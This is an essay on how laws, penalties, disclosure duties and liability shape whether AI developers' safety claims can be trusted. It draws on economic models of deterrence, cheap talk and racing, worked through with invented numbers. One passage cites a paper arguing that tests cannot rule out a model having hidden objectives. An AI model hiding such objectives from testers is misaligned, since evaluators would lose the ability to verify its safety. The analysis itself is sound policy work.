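# How laws and their enforcement affect whether AI developers' safety claims can be trusted

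## Why developers' good conduct is not enough

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems make many public statements about safety, including what tests they ran before releasing a model, what safeguards they built around it, and what they will do if a later model turns out to be dangerous. Customers, investors and governments rely on these statements but can seldom check them, because the companies hold most of the evidence. The law can require a company to act carefully or hand over evidence, and it can penalize it for false statements. Whether the law has these effects in practice depends a good deal on enforcement.

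Much of the vocabulary for this subject comes from *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) by Brundage, Avin and colleagues, a report by 59 researchers at AI companies, universities and policy institutes. At the time, AI companies mostly responded to worries about their products with ethics principles, which were short public commitments to values such as fairness, safety and privacy. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, counted at least 84 initiatives that had produced such statements. Brundage and colleagues thought the principles were a useful standard for judging behaviour, but they were not binding, and people outside a company usually could not tell whether it was following them.

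Mittelstadt explained why AI principles lack binding force by comparing AI development with medicine, which also relies on broad principles. A doctor has a fiduciary duty to the patient (a legal duty to put the patient's interests first), and professional bodies can punish a doctor who breaks it. An AI company's main fiduciary duty is to its shareholders. Fear of scandal may still push the company to behave well, but only while the public is paying attention, and employees who put the public first often suffer for it personally. The legal part of this comparison is now more dated than the part about reputation, because the EU and several US states have since passed AI laws.

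### Claims that someone could show to be false

Brundage and colleagues wanted developers to move from principles to verifiable claims. They define a verifiable claim as a statement precise enough to be shown false, and for which people can bring evidence and arguments about how likely it is to be true. One of their examples of what developers say is a promise to follow the data protocols the company has specified. An auditor with access to the right logs could catch the company breaking that promise. Another example is a promise to act in line with society's interests, which logs probably could not refute.

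Most of the report is about ways of producing evidence. It recommends audits by outsiders, "red team" exercises in which experts attack a system to find its weaknesses, rewards for people who report flaws, records that let investigators reconstruct an accident, and several measures involving computer hardware. None of its ten recommendations is for new legislation.

The report uses "trustworthy" in a narrow sense. A developer is trustworthy if it routinely gives enough evidence for the claims it makes. By that definition, a rather careless company could qualify if it reported its carelessness accurately and gave evidence for what it reported. Brundage and colleagues knew this and listed some of what they had left out, such as a developer's values and the recourse it offers to people its actions affect. They added that developers' actions are not all that matters, because "the existence and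 enforcement of relevant laws matters greatly". That sentence, offered as an example, is all they wrote about law there, so they asserted its importance without demonstrating it. They explain in an appendix that they narrowed the report over time to avoid overreach, partly in response to reviewers.

### What evidence cannot do by itself

They do give reasons elsewhere in the report. In an early footnote, they concede that some important claims cannot be verified, and that governments and standards organisations have to bring developers' incentives into line with the public interest. In the conclusion, they add three limits. Narrow claims are easier to verify than broad ones, but people care about the broad ones, such as whether a system is safe. Verifiable claims may go unchecked, since consumers often choose convenience over the values they profess. And nothing may happen when a claim turns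 out to be false, because the people an AI system harms often lack the power to make a company change course.

A law can help with the last two of these by giving an official the job of checking claims and by penalizing false ones. It can do less about broad claims. If nobody knows how to measure whether a system is safe in general, a law requiring proof of safety won't provide a way to do so. Regulators could still, as the paper suggests, restrict uses of AI for which there is not yet a way to ensure responsible development.

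In a shorter successor to the report, *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI*, published in *Science*, Avin, Belfield and colleagues (2021) argued more directly that evidence about a developer carries more weight where breaking a principle has meaningful consequences. Presumably, readers have more reason to believe what a company reports if they know it would face serious consequences for reporting falsely. Avin and colleagues also argued that audits build trust only if people trust the auditors and failing an audit has consequences for the company.

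*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) uses air travel as a comparison. It argues that passengers trust an aircraft maker because of the technologies, norms, laws and institutions that surround it, not because of its publicity about safety. A footnote acknowledges that recent crashes had shown such arrangements to be imperfect. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) attributes the Boeing 737 MAX disasters to excessive self-certification and deference, with commercial pressure overriding safety concerns. Aviation law was in place throughout, but too much of the checking had shifted to the manufacturer.

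Both reports describe private audit as a complement to state regulation, not a substitute for it. Brundage and colleagues want governments to set minimum standards for auditors and to punish negligent or misleading audits, roughly as in financial auditing, where public authorities provide "backstop enforcement". They do not want governments to carry out most audits themselves, because most governments struggle to hire enough experts and to keep pace with the technology.

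The same authors see some merit in relying on the market instead. Careful developers could use a good audit to win customers, and pressure from customers, investors and insurers could serve as a stopgap until formal rules arrive. They also grant that compulsory audits could burden innovators without a matching gain in safety. But without credible audits, a careless developer can make much the same claims as a careful one at lower cost, and some developers hardly sell to outside customers at all. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) argues that the market has not solved the problem so far, because buyers still cannot tell responsible AI from its imitation and therefore do not reward it.

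### Four ways a law can stand behind a claim

A claim has legal backing when a court or regulator can hold the developer liable if the claim is false or if the developer breaches the duty it describes. Four kinds of law can provide this backing. They cover what a developer does, what it must reveal, what it chooses to say, and what damage it causes.

**Duties of conduct** tell a developer how to act, whatever it has promised. The EU's AI Act is the clearest example. *LAAF* (2026), a paper on accountability for applications of language models, summarises the Act's rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and go into many products. Every provider of these models has documentation and copyright duties. Providers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, test them against deliberate attacks, report incidents and maintain cybersecurity. Such a provider must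 run these tests whether or not it announces them, so skipping them is a breach even if it never claimed to have done them. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can demand information from these providers, require changes and impose fines.

**Disclosure duties** require a developer to publish or report specified information. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) records that California's SB 53 requires large developers of the most capable models to publish a safety framework and transparency reports and to report critical safety incidents. The state's attorney general can sue for civil penalties. Such a duty creates a public record that employees, journalists and officials can compare with what the company does, though it does not necessarily make a model safer. It can also bring out facts that a company would rather keep quiet. Avin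 and colleagues note that a developer has little reason to share its own AI incidents voluntarily, since it would be embarrassed while its competitors might stay silent.

**Deception law** forbids misleading people, whatever the product. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is a principal enforcer on behalf of consumers. According to the FTC's summary of its powers (2025), a practice is deceptive if it involves a material statement or omission that is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably. For example, Workado advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98 percent accurate. Independent testing found 53 percent accuracy on general-purpose text, according to the FTC's April 2025 complaint. The agency alleged that the claim was false, misleading or unsubstantiated. The inclusion of "unsubstantiated" means a company can get into trouble merely for lacking evidence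 for its claim.

Workado settled. Under the final order, as the FTC describes it, the company may make claims about how well its detectors work only if the claims are not misleading and it has competent and reliable evidence for them at the time. It must keep that evidence, which in effect makes its advertising claims verifiable, and file a compliance report every year for four years.

The FTC can begin with a civil investigative demand, which is a compulsory request for documents, testimony or written answers. If it has reason to believe that a company broke the law, it can bring a case before an administrative law judge, which may end in an order to stop, or ask a federal court for an injunction. For deceptive practices in general, the agency can obtain civil penalties only from a company that breaches an earlier order or a specific rule, or that knowingly repeats a practice the agency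 has already condemned in a litigated case against someone else. To win compensation for consumers after an order, it must file another lawsuit and prove that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. The settlement terms that the FTC listed for Workado therefore include no fine, but the company could be fined up to $53,088 for each later breach of the order. Securities law separately protects investors, and both they and the financial regulator can enforce it in court.

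**Civil liability** lets an injured person sue for damages after the harm, without a regulator's involvement. Consumers in the EU have had this right against makers of defective products since 1985, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*. *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a guide by the law firm Gibson Dunn, explains that a new directive brings stand-alone software under strict liability and creates duties to disclose evidence in litigation. Under strict liability, the claimant must show a defect and the damage it caused, but not that the maker was careless. If an AI system that controls a boiler misfires and burns down a house, the owner could sue the system's developer without finding out what its engineers did wrong. The law firm Reed Smith adds that the directive introduces rebuttable presumptions, which are points a court accepts in the claimant's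 favour unless the company disproves them.

These rules are too new to have produced any judgments. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write them into national law, and products already on the market before that date stay under the old regime unless someone substantially modifies them (Product Law Perspective, 2026). According to Goodwin's *EU Updates its Product Liability Regime* (2025), the directive became the main route to compensation for consumers harmed by AI after the Commission shelved a separate AI Liability Directive. Members of the European Parliament were still split over reviving AI liability rules in October 2026 (Stanciuc, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, 2026).

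Civil liability is particularly hard to apply to AI. *Acting with AI* (2026) points out that most judges and juries lack the machine learning expertise needed to judge whether an AI system's outputs were "reasonable". Strict liability removes the need to prove that the developer was careless, but someone still has to establish that the product was defective. Liability also depends on damage, so a developer may owe nothing under civil liability for a false safety claim that leads to no injury.

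### Existence, enforcement and checkability

A law can back a claim before anyone enforces it, and enforcement does not guarantee that anyone could find out whether the claim is true. The AI Act became law in 2024, and the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, gives 2028 as the year of full effect. The Commission and national authorities began enforcing the Act's rules on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). Regulators with the power to enforce rules may still lack the staff to do it. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, described mounting questions about whether European regulators have the resources they need.

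Whether a safety claim can be checked is a separate question from whether a law covers it. Anyone with access to a public model can rerun a published benchmark, with or without a law. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) argues that recent rules, including the AI Act and SB 53, presume evidence that current tests cannot provide, such as evidence that a model has no hidden objectives. Tests show what a model does in the situations the testers thought of, and good results there do not rule out worse behaviour elsewhere. This is a position paper, and its account of where regulation is heading is a qualitative argument rather than a measured trend. If the paper is right, a regulator that strictly enforced such a rule could confirm that a company had run the tests and filed the documents, but still would not know whether the claim was true.

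A statute's text and dates of application are enough to establish that a law exists. Evidence of enforcement includes demands for information, lawsuits, orders, fines and judgments, as well as the agencies' budgets and staff. The public record understates enforcement. FTC investigations, for example, are generally non-public until the agency files a complaint. Whether a claim can be checked depends on the claim itself, the access outsiders have, and whether competent people with that access reach the same answer.

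## How penalties change what one developer does and says

A company tempted to break a rule could gain from doing so but risks getting caught. Jeremy Bentham analysed this trade-off in 1789, but economists then mostly neglected it until Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968) treated lawbreaking as an ordinary economic choice. In Becker's account, people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from any other use of their time and resources. Becker meant this to cover tax evasion and white-collar crime as well as robbery. The account fits companies fairly well, since they employ people to calculate expected gains and losses.

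### The expected penalty

For a company that cares only about money and does not mind risk, obeying a rule pays when

*pF + R > G*

*G* is what the company would gain from a breach, *F* is the penalty, and *p* is the probability that someone finds the breach and proves it, so the expected penalty is *pF*. *R* is the reputational loss the company expects from a breach, allowing for the chance that nobody notices.

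A hypothetical developer with a turnover of $20 billion a year can gain $20 million by skipping some required safety tests and releasing a model early. The table gives its expected penalty when the maximum is a fixed sum and when it is a share of turnover. AI statutes now use both kinds of maximum.

| Maximum penalty | 2% chance of proof | 10% chance of proof | Certain proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $20,000 | $100,000 | $1 million |
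| $600 million (3% of turnover) | $12 million | $60 million | $600 million |

The $1 million penalty never deters this developer, because even certain punishment would leave it $19 million ahead. If each skipped test counted as a separate breach, a regulator would still have to prove more than 20 breaches for the penalties to exceed the gain. The $600 million penalty deters the developer only if the chance of proof is above about 3.3%, so it is too small at 2% and more than enough at 10%.

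A developer's expected penalty is the chance that a violation is proved multiplied by the fine, so raising one does little if the other is very low. Suppose better audits raise the chance of proof from 2% to 10%. This adds $48 million to the expected penalty if the maximum fine is $600 million, but only $80,000 if the maximum is $1 million. Raising the maximum fine accomplishes nothing if outsiders have no way to discover a skipped test.

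Reputation can fill some of the gap. With the larger ceiling and a 2% chance of proof, the developer would comply if discovery also cost it more than $400 million in lost business. With the smaller ceiling and a 10% chance, the figure is about $200 million. But reputational losses, like penalties, depend on discovery. In *law, public enforcement of*, a survey of the field, Polinsky and Shavell (2008) point out that disapproval often fails to control behaviour because other people may never see the offence, or because the offender gains too much from it.

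### How large a fine should be, and how often to check

Polinsky and Shavell show that if the chance of detection is fixed, the best fine equals the harm divided by that chance. If a breach does $50 million of harm and regulators prove such breaches one time in ten, the fine should be $500 million. The company's expected fine then equals the harm it causes. It will still commit the breach if it gains more than $50 million, which is the right outcome under this theory.

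Becker's work is the source of the argument that a government could save money by setting enormous fines and hardly ever checking, since deterrence depends only on the size of the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught. Polinsky and Shavell give several reasons not to go that far: some offenders dislike risk, the public may think a huge fine unfair, and an offender who already faces the maximum has no reason to choose a smaller offence over a larger one. Rare checks also produce little evidence about which safety claims are true, even if the fear of a fine keeps most companies honest.

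A company's decision depends on its own estimate of the chance of getting caught. If a regulator hires more investigators, companies may not change their behavior until they notice. Becker reports that people with experience of the courts commonly think the likelihood of punishment matters more than its severity, but adds that none of the prominent theories explains why. In the simple formula above, doubling the likelihood has the same effect as doubling the severity.

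Penalties deter less when investigators make mistakes, whether they clear the guilty or condemn the innocent. Suppose an investigation wrongly clears a guilty company with probability *a* and wrongly condemns an innocent one with probability *b*. A guilty company expects to pay *p*(1 − *a*)*F*, and an innocent one expects to pay *pbF*. The company's incentive to comply is the difference, *p*(1 − *a* − *b*)*F*. With *a* at 20% and *b* at 10%, the $60 million in the table falls to $42 million. If investigators do no better than chance, it falls to zero. So if no test can settle whether a model has hidden objectives, even a very large fine for false claims about them would do little to make those claims more reliable.

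The invented developer also decides as a single person would, but in a real company the people who skip the tests are usually not the shareholders who pay the fine. Polinsky and Shavell argue that a company facing the right expected fine will use contracts and monitoring to control its staff. They also note that settlements, which are common, tend to dilute deterrence, because a company settles only if it expects a trial to be worse for it. A settlement also sets no precedent from which other companies could learn what the law requires.

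### Why anyone would believe a safety claim

The same calculation applies to lying, except that a developer benefits from a false claim only if people believe it, whereas skipping a test saves money regardless of what people believe.

Economists call a statement "cheap talk" if it takes nothing to make and lying carries no penalty. In the standard model, from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), a well-informed sender gives a message to a receiver, who then makes a decision that affects them both. The sender reveals only a range in which the truth lies, and how much the message conveys depends on how closely their interests align. *Cheap Talk* (2024), a set of lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, explains that full honesty is possible if their interests coincide, and that messages are worthless if their interests are directly opposed. Cheap talk also conveys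 nothing if the sender always wants to look as good as possible. Developers and customers both want to avoid disasters, but a developer nearly always wants customers to think its model is safer than they otherwise would.

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) reached a much more hopeful conclusion by assuming that sellers could keep quiet but could not lie. Suppose a seller has a closed box that can hold up to 100 apples and says it contains at least six. A sensible buyer concludes that it contains exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If the seller says nothing, the buyer should assume the box is empty. Sellers can foresee this, so they disclose everything. *Good news and bad news* (Milgrom, 1981) used a separate model and also found that buyers assume anything a salesman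 withholds is unfavourable. This reasoning is known as the unravelling argument, because silence stops being safe for one seller after another.

Grossman ruled out lies partly to find out what a duty to disclose would add to a law against lying. He also limited this part of the paper to facts that an outsider could easily check after the sale, such as the weight of a diamond. A doctor's claim to be "the best ulcer doctor in the world" does not qualify, and neither does a developer's claim that its model is safe.

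### Three developers with different scores

In this example with invented numbers, three developers take the same safety test and score 90, 60 and 30. Customers know the three scores but not which developer got which. A developer gains $500,000 in sales for each point customers believe it scored.

**If the developers can stay silent but cannot lie,** customers learn all three scores. If every developer stayed silent, customers would credit each with the average score of 60, so the best developer publishes its 90 and gains $15 million. Customers would then credit the other two with their average of 45, so the middle developer publishes its 60. Customers then know that the silent developer scored 30.

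**If lying carries no penalty,** all three developers announce a score of 90. Customers learn nothing from the announcements and credit each developer with 60. The best developer gets $15 million less than its true score would bring, and the worst gets $15 million more. A developer that quietly spent money to raise its score from 30 to 90 would earn no more than before, because it was already announcing 90.

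**If a false score carries an expected penalty of $12 million,** as with the $600 million fine and a 2% chance of proof, the worst developer still lies. In one stable outcome, it claims 90 and the other two tell the truth. Customers know that a developer claiming 90 could have a true score of 90 or 30, so they treat the claim as a 60. Lying earns the worst developer $15 million more than honesty would, which exceeds the expected penalty. The middle developer has no reason to lie, because claiming 90 would earn it no more than claiming its true 60. Customers can now identify the middle developer, but they cannot tell the safest developer from the worst.

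**If the expected penalty is $60 million,** no developer lies, because even a lie that customers fully believed would bring the worst developer only $30 million. The best developer now gets credit for its 90, although it would have told the truth anyway. Punishing false claims therefore helps honest companies by making their true claims credible.

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) generalizes this to many levels of quality and a cost that grows with the size of the lie. If lying costs nothing, the model reduces to cheap talk. If the cost is very high, senders come close to telling the truth. In between, almost all senders exaggerate and readers discount every claim accordingly, so a sender who reported the plain truth would look worse than they really were. The senders at the top all make the same highest claims, so readers cannot tell them apart. Kartik gives three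 sources of lying costs: penalties after a random check, the effort of falsifying records, and people's dislike of lying. The last might matter in a company whose engineers have to sign their names to a report.

### When silence pays

Unravelling also requires customers to be confident that a developer knows its own score. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information that would move the share price without affecting the firm's future earnings. Dye (2015), in *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure*, describes an explanation that later work took up: outsiders cannot tell a manager who is hiding bad news from one who has no news.

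Suppose each developer in the example has only an even chance of having run the test, and an untested developer cannot prove that it is untested. Developers that scored 90 or 60 still publish. The silent group contains three untested developers for every one that scored 30. Untested developers average 60, so customers treat a silent developer as if it had scored (3 × 60 + 30) / 4, or 52.5. A developer that knows it scored 30 therefore earns $11.25 million more by staying silent than by publishing. It has not lied, and deception law would cover its silence only if the omission was likely to mislead.

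This situation is common in AI, where outsiders often do not know which tests a company has run. Companies can also stay silent for other reasons. Grossman's proof fails if disclosure hurts the seller, and detailed test results may well help competitors or attackers. The proof also assumes that customers think hard about what a seller has left out, which many real customers do not.

The main theoretical objection to punishing false safety claims is that a company that can be punished only for what it states can protect itself by stating less. A developer with a poor score might leave out the score and say that it "tests its models extensively", which is true but tells customers almost nothing. In Grossman's model this does no harm, because customers assume the worst that the words allow. Kartik reaches a similar result for vague statements, which the sender can make without penalty as long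 as the truth falls somewhere within them. But if customers are unsure what the developer knows, they will read a vague statement more generously.

Penalties may also stop honest developers from publishing their scores. Suppose no developer publishes, so customers assume the safest developer would score 60. Publishing its true score of 90 would bring it $15 million. But if it thinks there is a 5% chance that a court will wrongly find the score false and impose the $600 million penalty, the expected penalty is $30 million, so it would not publish. The larger the penalty, the smaller the chance of error needed to deter it. A regulator can reduce the problem by specifying exactly how companies should measure the score, or by punishing only companies that had no reasonable basis for their claim.

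### Making disclosure compulsory

A law could require companies to publish the score. A developer that scored 30 would then break the law by staying silent as well as by lying, and customers would know that every developer that has run the test must report its score. Grossman concedes that such a duty seems useful when customers have no idea what to ask, as with the many possible defects of a house. Buyers of AI systems often don't know what to ask either.

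The duty still needs enforcement. In Dye's 2015 model, sellers must disclose what they know, and if an investigator catches them withholding it, they pay damages equal to a multiple of what buyers overpaid. If the seller keeps the original payment, withholding remains profitable unless that multiple exceeds one divided by the chance of detection. With a 10% chance, damages would have to be more than ten times the overpayment. The developer hiding a 30 would have to face more than $112.5 million in damages on extra sales of $11.25 million.

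Dye found that below that threshold, larger damages often lead sellers to disclose less. The damages in the model go to the buyers, who will pay more for a product sold without disclosure if they may be compensated later. The higher price makes silence more attractive to sellers. A fine paid to the government would not raise the price in this way.

A duty to publish test results can also discourage a developer from testing. In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, Polinsky and Shavell (2006) compare firms that must reveal what they know with firms that may keep quiet. Consumers clearly gain from seeing whatever information exists, but firms investigate more when they can withhold unfavourable results, so voluntary disclosure could leave society better off. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, had more firmly favoured mandatory disclosure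 by sellers, finding that voluntary disclosure gives people too much incentive to acquire information. Developers can use safety tests to fix a model as well as to advertise it, so discouraging testing would presumably be a real loss. Lawmakers can avoid this problem by requiring developers to run the tests as well as publish the results, which makes the disclosure duty partly a duty of conduct.

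Grossman worried that disclosure laws tend to be very broad. A seller who fears a lawsuit over an undisclosed fact will disclose an enormous amount, much of it irrelevant, and buyers then struggle to find what matters. He preferred no such law where disclosing the important facts costs nothing, but urged "extreme caution" about extending that conclusion to cases where disclosure is costly. For AI developers, his worry seems a better argument for requiring a short list of specified measurements than for letting developers decide what to disclose.

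A company that has broken a rule may also need a reason to report itself. Polinsky and Shavell propose setting the fine for a self-reported breach slightly below the expected fine for staying quiet. In the first example, a company facing a 10% chance of a $600 million fine would rather report the breach and pay $59 million for certain. Deterrence hardly changes, and the regulator saves the cost of an investigation. Early notice can also limit the damage, as with an oil spill.

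### Paying for harm

Grossman suggested that sellers could guarantee the outcome when a claim about quality is too broad or too costly to check. A carmaker may be unable to prove that a car is well built, but it can promise to pay if the car breaks down. Buyers should then be suspicious of any seller who offers less than a full warranty.

Civil liability works somewhat like a compulsory warranty, and it extends to people who never bought the product. It can also make safety claims matter less, because a customer who will be fully compensated has less need to know how likely the harm is. In Polinsky and Shavell's disclosure model, strict liability makes firms indifferent about revealing a product's risks, and compulsory and voluntary disclosure have the same effect. Customers can rely on compensation only to the extent that the company can pay it.

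Suppose a careless release has a 1% chance of causing $50 billion of harm, and the developer has $10 billion in assets. The expected harm is $500 million. But the developer can lose at most $10 billion, so its own expected loss is $100 million. It would refuse to spend $200 million on a precaution that removed the danger completely. Economists call such a company "judgment-proof".

A regulator can deal with part of this problem by penalizing the careless release itself. In Polinsky and Shavell's example of chemicals stored in a substandard tank, the authorities can fine the owner for the bad tank or wait for a spill. The fine for the tank can be smaller because most bad tanks never leak. In the AI example, a fine of $500 million would be enough if regulators caught every careless release. If they caught one in ten, the fine would have to be $5 billion, which the developer could still pay.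 If they caught one in fifty, it would have to be $25 billion, more than the developer could pay, so low detection undermines safety rules as well as lawsuits.

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, lists four considerations for choosing between the two approaches: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run. For AI, developers usually know far more about their models than officials do, which favours liability. Regulation is favoured for the largest risks, where a company might be unable to pay for the harm, and for harms that victims cannot trace. For example, someone who loses money to a cloned voice may never learn which company's model produced it. Shavell concludes, in the 1983 working-paper version, that the law should directly constrain activities with significant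 hazards to health or the environment.

Strict liability gives a developer a reason to deploy less, which safety rules alone do not. A developer that has passed every required test may still impose some risk on other people each time it deploys a model. Under rules alone it pays nothing for that remaining risk, whereas under strict liability it pays for whatever harm occurs. Shavell's companion paper, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), found that neither approach was necessarily better and that using both was generally best. The regulator's limited knowledge weakens the rules, while the chance that a developer will escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay weakens liability.

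### Charging for a catastrophe in advance

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes so large that nobody could compensate the victims. Ordinary damages give a developer little reason to prevent these. Weil proposes that courts add punitive damages in smaller cases, to make the developer pay for the catastrophe it risked.

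Suppose that releasing a model carries a one in 100,000 chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, which is an expected harm of $10 million. It also carries a 1% chance of a related minor accident, and that accident happens and does $5 million of damage. Under the formula for fines, the court would have to award $10 million divided by 1%, or $1 billion, on top of the $5 million to make the developer face the full risk in advance.

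American law would not currently allow this. Claimants generally have to prove negligence, and the law greatly limits punitive damages, according to *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil's summary of the proposal. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* would extend to AI the strict liability that already covers abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite. The framework also includes compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to an announcement of a talk by Weil (Harvard College, 2026). Insurance would help cover awards larger than a developer's assets, and insurers would have reason to check the developer's safety claims before setting a price.

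One objection is that developers would concentrate on preventing the small accidents that lead to lawsuits, which might remove the warning signs of a catastrophe without making it less likely. Weil accepts that this could be a problem, and would allow punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest precautions against the smaller harm would also reduce the larger risk. Courts would have to decide which precautions do both. A filter that stops a chatbot from insulting people probably wouldn't, but better control over what an AI agent can do might.

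Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung see tort law mainly as a way to fill gaps until regulation arrives. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, disagrees, arguing that liability directly addresses the central problem that developers impose risks on other people without paying for them. Weil says most critics of the proposal doubt either that lawmakers would adopt it or that AI poses catastrophic risks.

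The estimates are a concern even for someone who accepts the risk and ignores the politics. Ordinary strict liability concerns harm that has already occurred, but Weil's version also requires a court to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened. In the example above, changing that probability from one in 100,000 to one in 10 million would reduce the punitive damages from $1 billion to $10 million.

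## How a common rule changes competition between developers

A developer willing to spend another month on safety tests may skip them if it expects a rival to release first. The calculations for a single developer left this out because they treated the gain from breaking a rule as fixed, but in practice the gain depends on what competitors do.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models an extreme case in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI and only the winner matters. Each team has some level of ability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest ability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster. The model also includes "enmity", which is 0 if a team doesn't care who succeeds and 1 if a rival's success would be as bad for it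 as a disaster.

Cutting safety a little makes a team more likely to win, so teams keep cutting until the extra risk of disaster cancels out the benefit. This is a Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice. If ability varies between 0 and 1, enmity is 1 and no team knows any team's ability, including its own, the formulas give a 50% chance of disaster with two teams and 80% with five. With two teams, halving the enmity reduces that chance to zero. If enmity stays at 1 but every team knows every team's ability, the chance rises to 67% with two teams and 83% with five.

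The last result concerns disclosure of how capable the teams are, not how careful they are. A leader that knows it is far ahead can take precautions without losing its lead, while one that knows it is barely ahead takes almost none. The result is therefore not an argument against a law that makes developers publish their safety measures, unless the publications also reveal how close the race is.

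In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) assume only that arriving first brings at least a moderate advantage. They treat companies as caring only about profit and analyse a single round of competition, and they regard both simplifications as pessimistic. They conclude that companies could end up investing less in safety than they would all prefer. Drug companies also gain from speed, yet they mostly avoid such a race. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that regulation, liability and market pressure have raised the minimum level of safety in that industry. They acknowledge that arriving late is sometimes an advantage, in which case companies would have less reason to hurry.

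### A sanction on both developers

Two developers, A and B, each decide whether to be careful or cut corners. The table shows their profits in invented units.

| | B is careful | B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A cuts corners** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B is careful, A gets 4 by cutting corners and 3 by being careful. If B cuts corners, A gets 1 by doing the same and 0 by being careful. A therefore cuts corners whatever it expects B to do, and so does B. Each gets 1, although each would have got 3 if both had been careful.

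Now a law imposes an expected sanction of 2 on cutting corners, such as a penalty of 20 with a one in ten chance of proof. A developer that cuts corners then earns 2 against a careful rival and −1 against a careless one, while a careful developer still earns 3 and 0. Both developers are therefore careful, whatever they expect of each other, as they would be under any expected sanction above 1. Neither incurs the penalty, and each earns 3 instead of 1, so even a selfish company could want such a law, provided that it binds rivals too. The law also makes promises more believable, because without it a developer that promised to be careful would profit by breaking its word.

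### When evidence about a rival is enough

Perhaps developer A gets only 2 from cutting corners when B is careful, because many customers would switch to B's safer product. A then does best by doing whatever B does. If A thinks B will be careful with probability *p*, A expects 3*p* from being careful and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) from cutting corners, so being careful is better if *p* is above one half.

In this version, each developer needs only good enough evidence about the other, and no sanction is necessary. Brundage and colleagues intended verifiable claims to serve this purpose, among others, by letting a developer check that its competitors were following best practices.

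In the original game, A would cut corners even if evidence made it certain that B was careful, because A's expected payoff is 3*p* + 1 from cutting corners and 3*p* from being careful. Evidence could still help if the developers expected to face the same choice repeatedly. Each could be careful until it caught the other cutting corners, and then cut corners forever. A developer that cheated would get 4 once and 1 in every later round, instead of 3 each time, so it would not gain by cheating if there was always at least a one in three chance of another round. This works only if developers catch each other quickly. Askell and colleagues also point out that very rapid AI progress could make the competition more like a single round.

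Felstead (2026) reports in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that Anthropic has said it would expect to slow or pause development if other leading developers verifiably did so too. If the company means it, evidence that the others had slowed or paused should be enough for it to do the same. In 2023, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, asked all developers to pause the training of new models for six months, and none did. Felstead's explanation is that no company could be confident the others would follow, but some may have been unwilling to pause even with that confidence.

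Some experimental evidence suggests that people respond to a rival's carelessness by being less careful themselves. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which paired participants chose between safe and unsafe development in each round. Unsafe choices brought faster progress and more money, but raised the player's own risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Among 338 participants, the most robust predictor of an unsafe choice was that the opponent had just made one. Players who fell behind also tended to take more risks. Contrary to the researchers' main prediction, people were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. The findings about rivals came from exploratory analysis, and companies might behave differently from participants in an experiment.

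### When the law covers only one developer

If the sanction of 2 applies only to A, B still does better by cutting corners. A can expect this, so it is careful and gets 0, because cutting corners would leave it with −1. B gets 4. A would have been better off with no law, when it got 1.

Whether the public is safer depends on where the danger comes from. If each product endangers only its own users, A's remaining users are better protected, though many others may have switched to B. If the danger comes mainly from whoever is in the lead, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model, the law may put the careless developer in the lead.

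A could also move abroad, where it would get 1 instead of 0. Askell and colleagues thought AI companies could generally relocate easily, so national laws might lead countries to compete for companies instead of making development more responsible. A country can make its law harder to escape by applying it to everyone who sells there, wherever they are based. A could then escape it only by giving up that country's customers, which it would not do if they were worth more than 1. B would be in the same position if it sold there.

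Governments can face the same problem as developers. Suppose two countries have one developer each and care only about its profits. Each country gets 3 if both regulate and 1 if neither does. If only one regulates, it gets 0 and the other gets 4. These are the same payoffs as in the original table, so both governments choose not to regulate. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes a similar problem between the United States and China, whose governments say they support responsible AI but delay or weaken concrete limits because they see AI as a race. Real governments also answer to the people whom unsafe AI would harm, which gives them a reason to regulate even if others don't.

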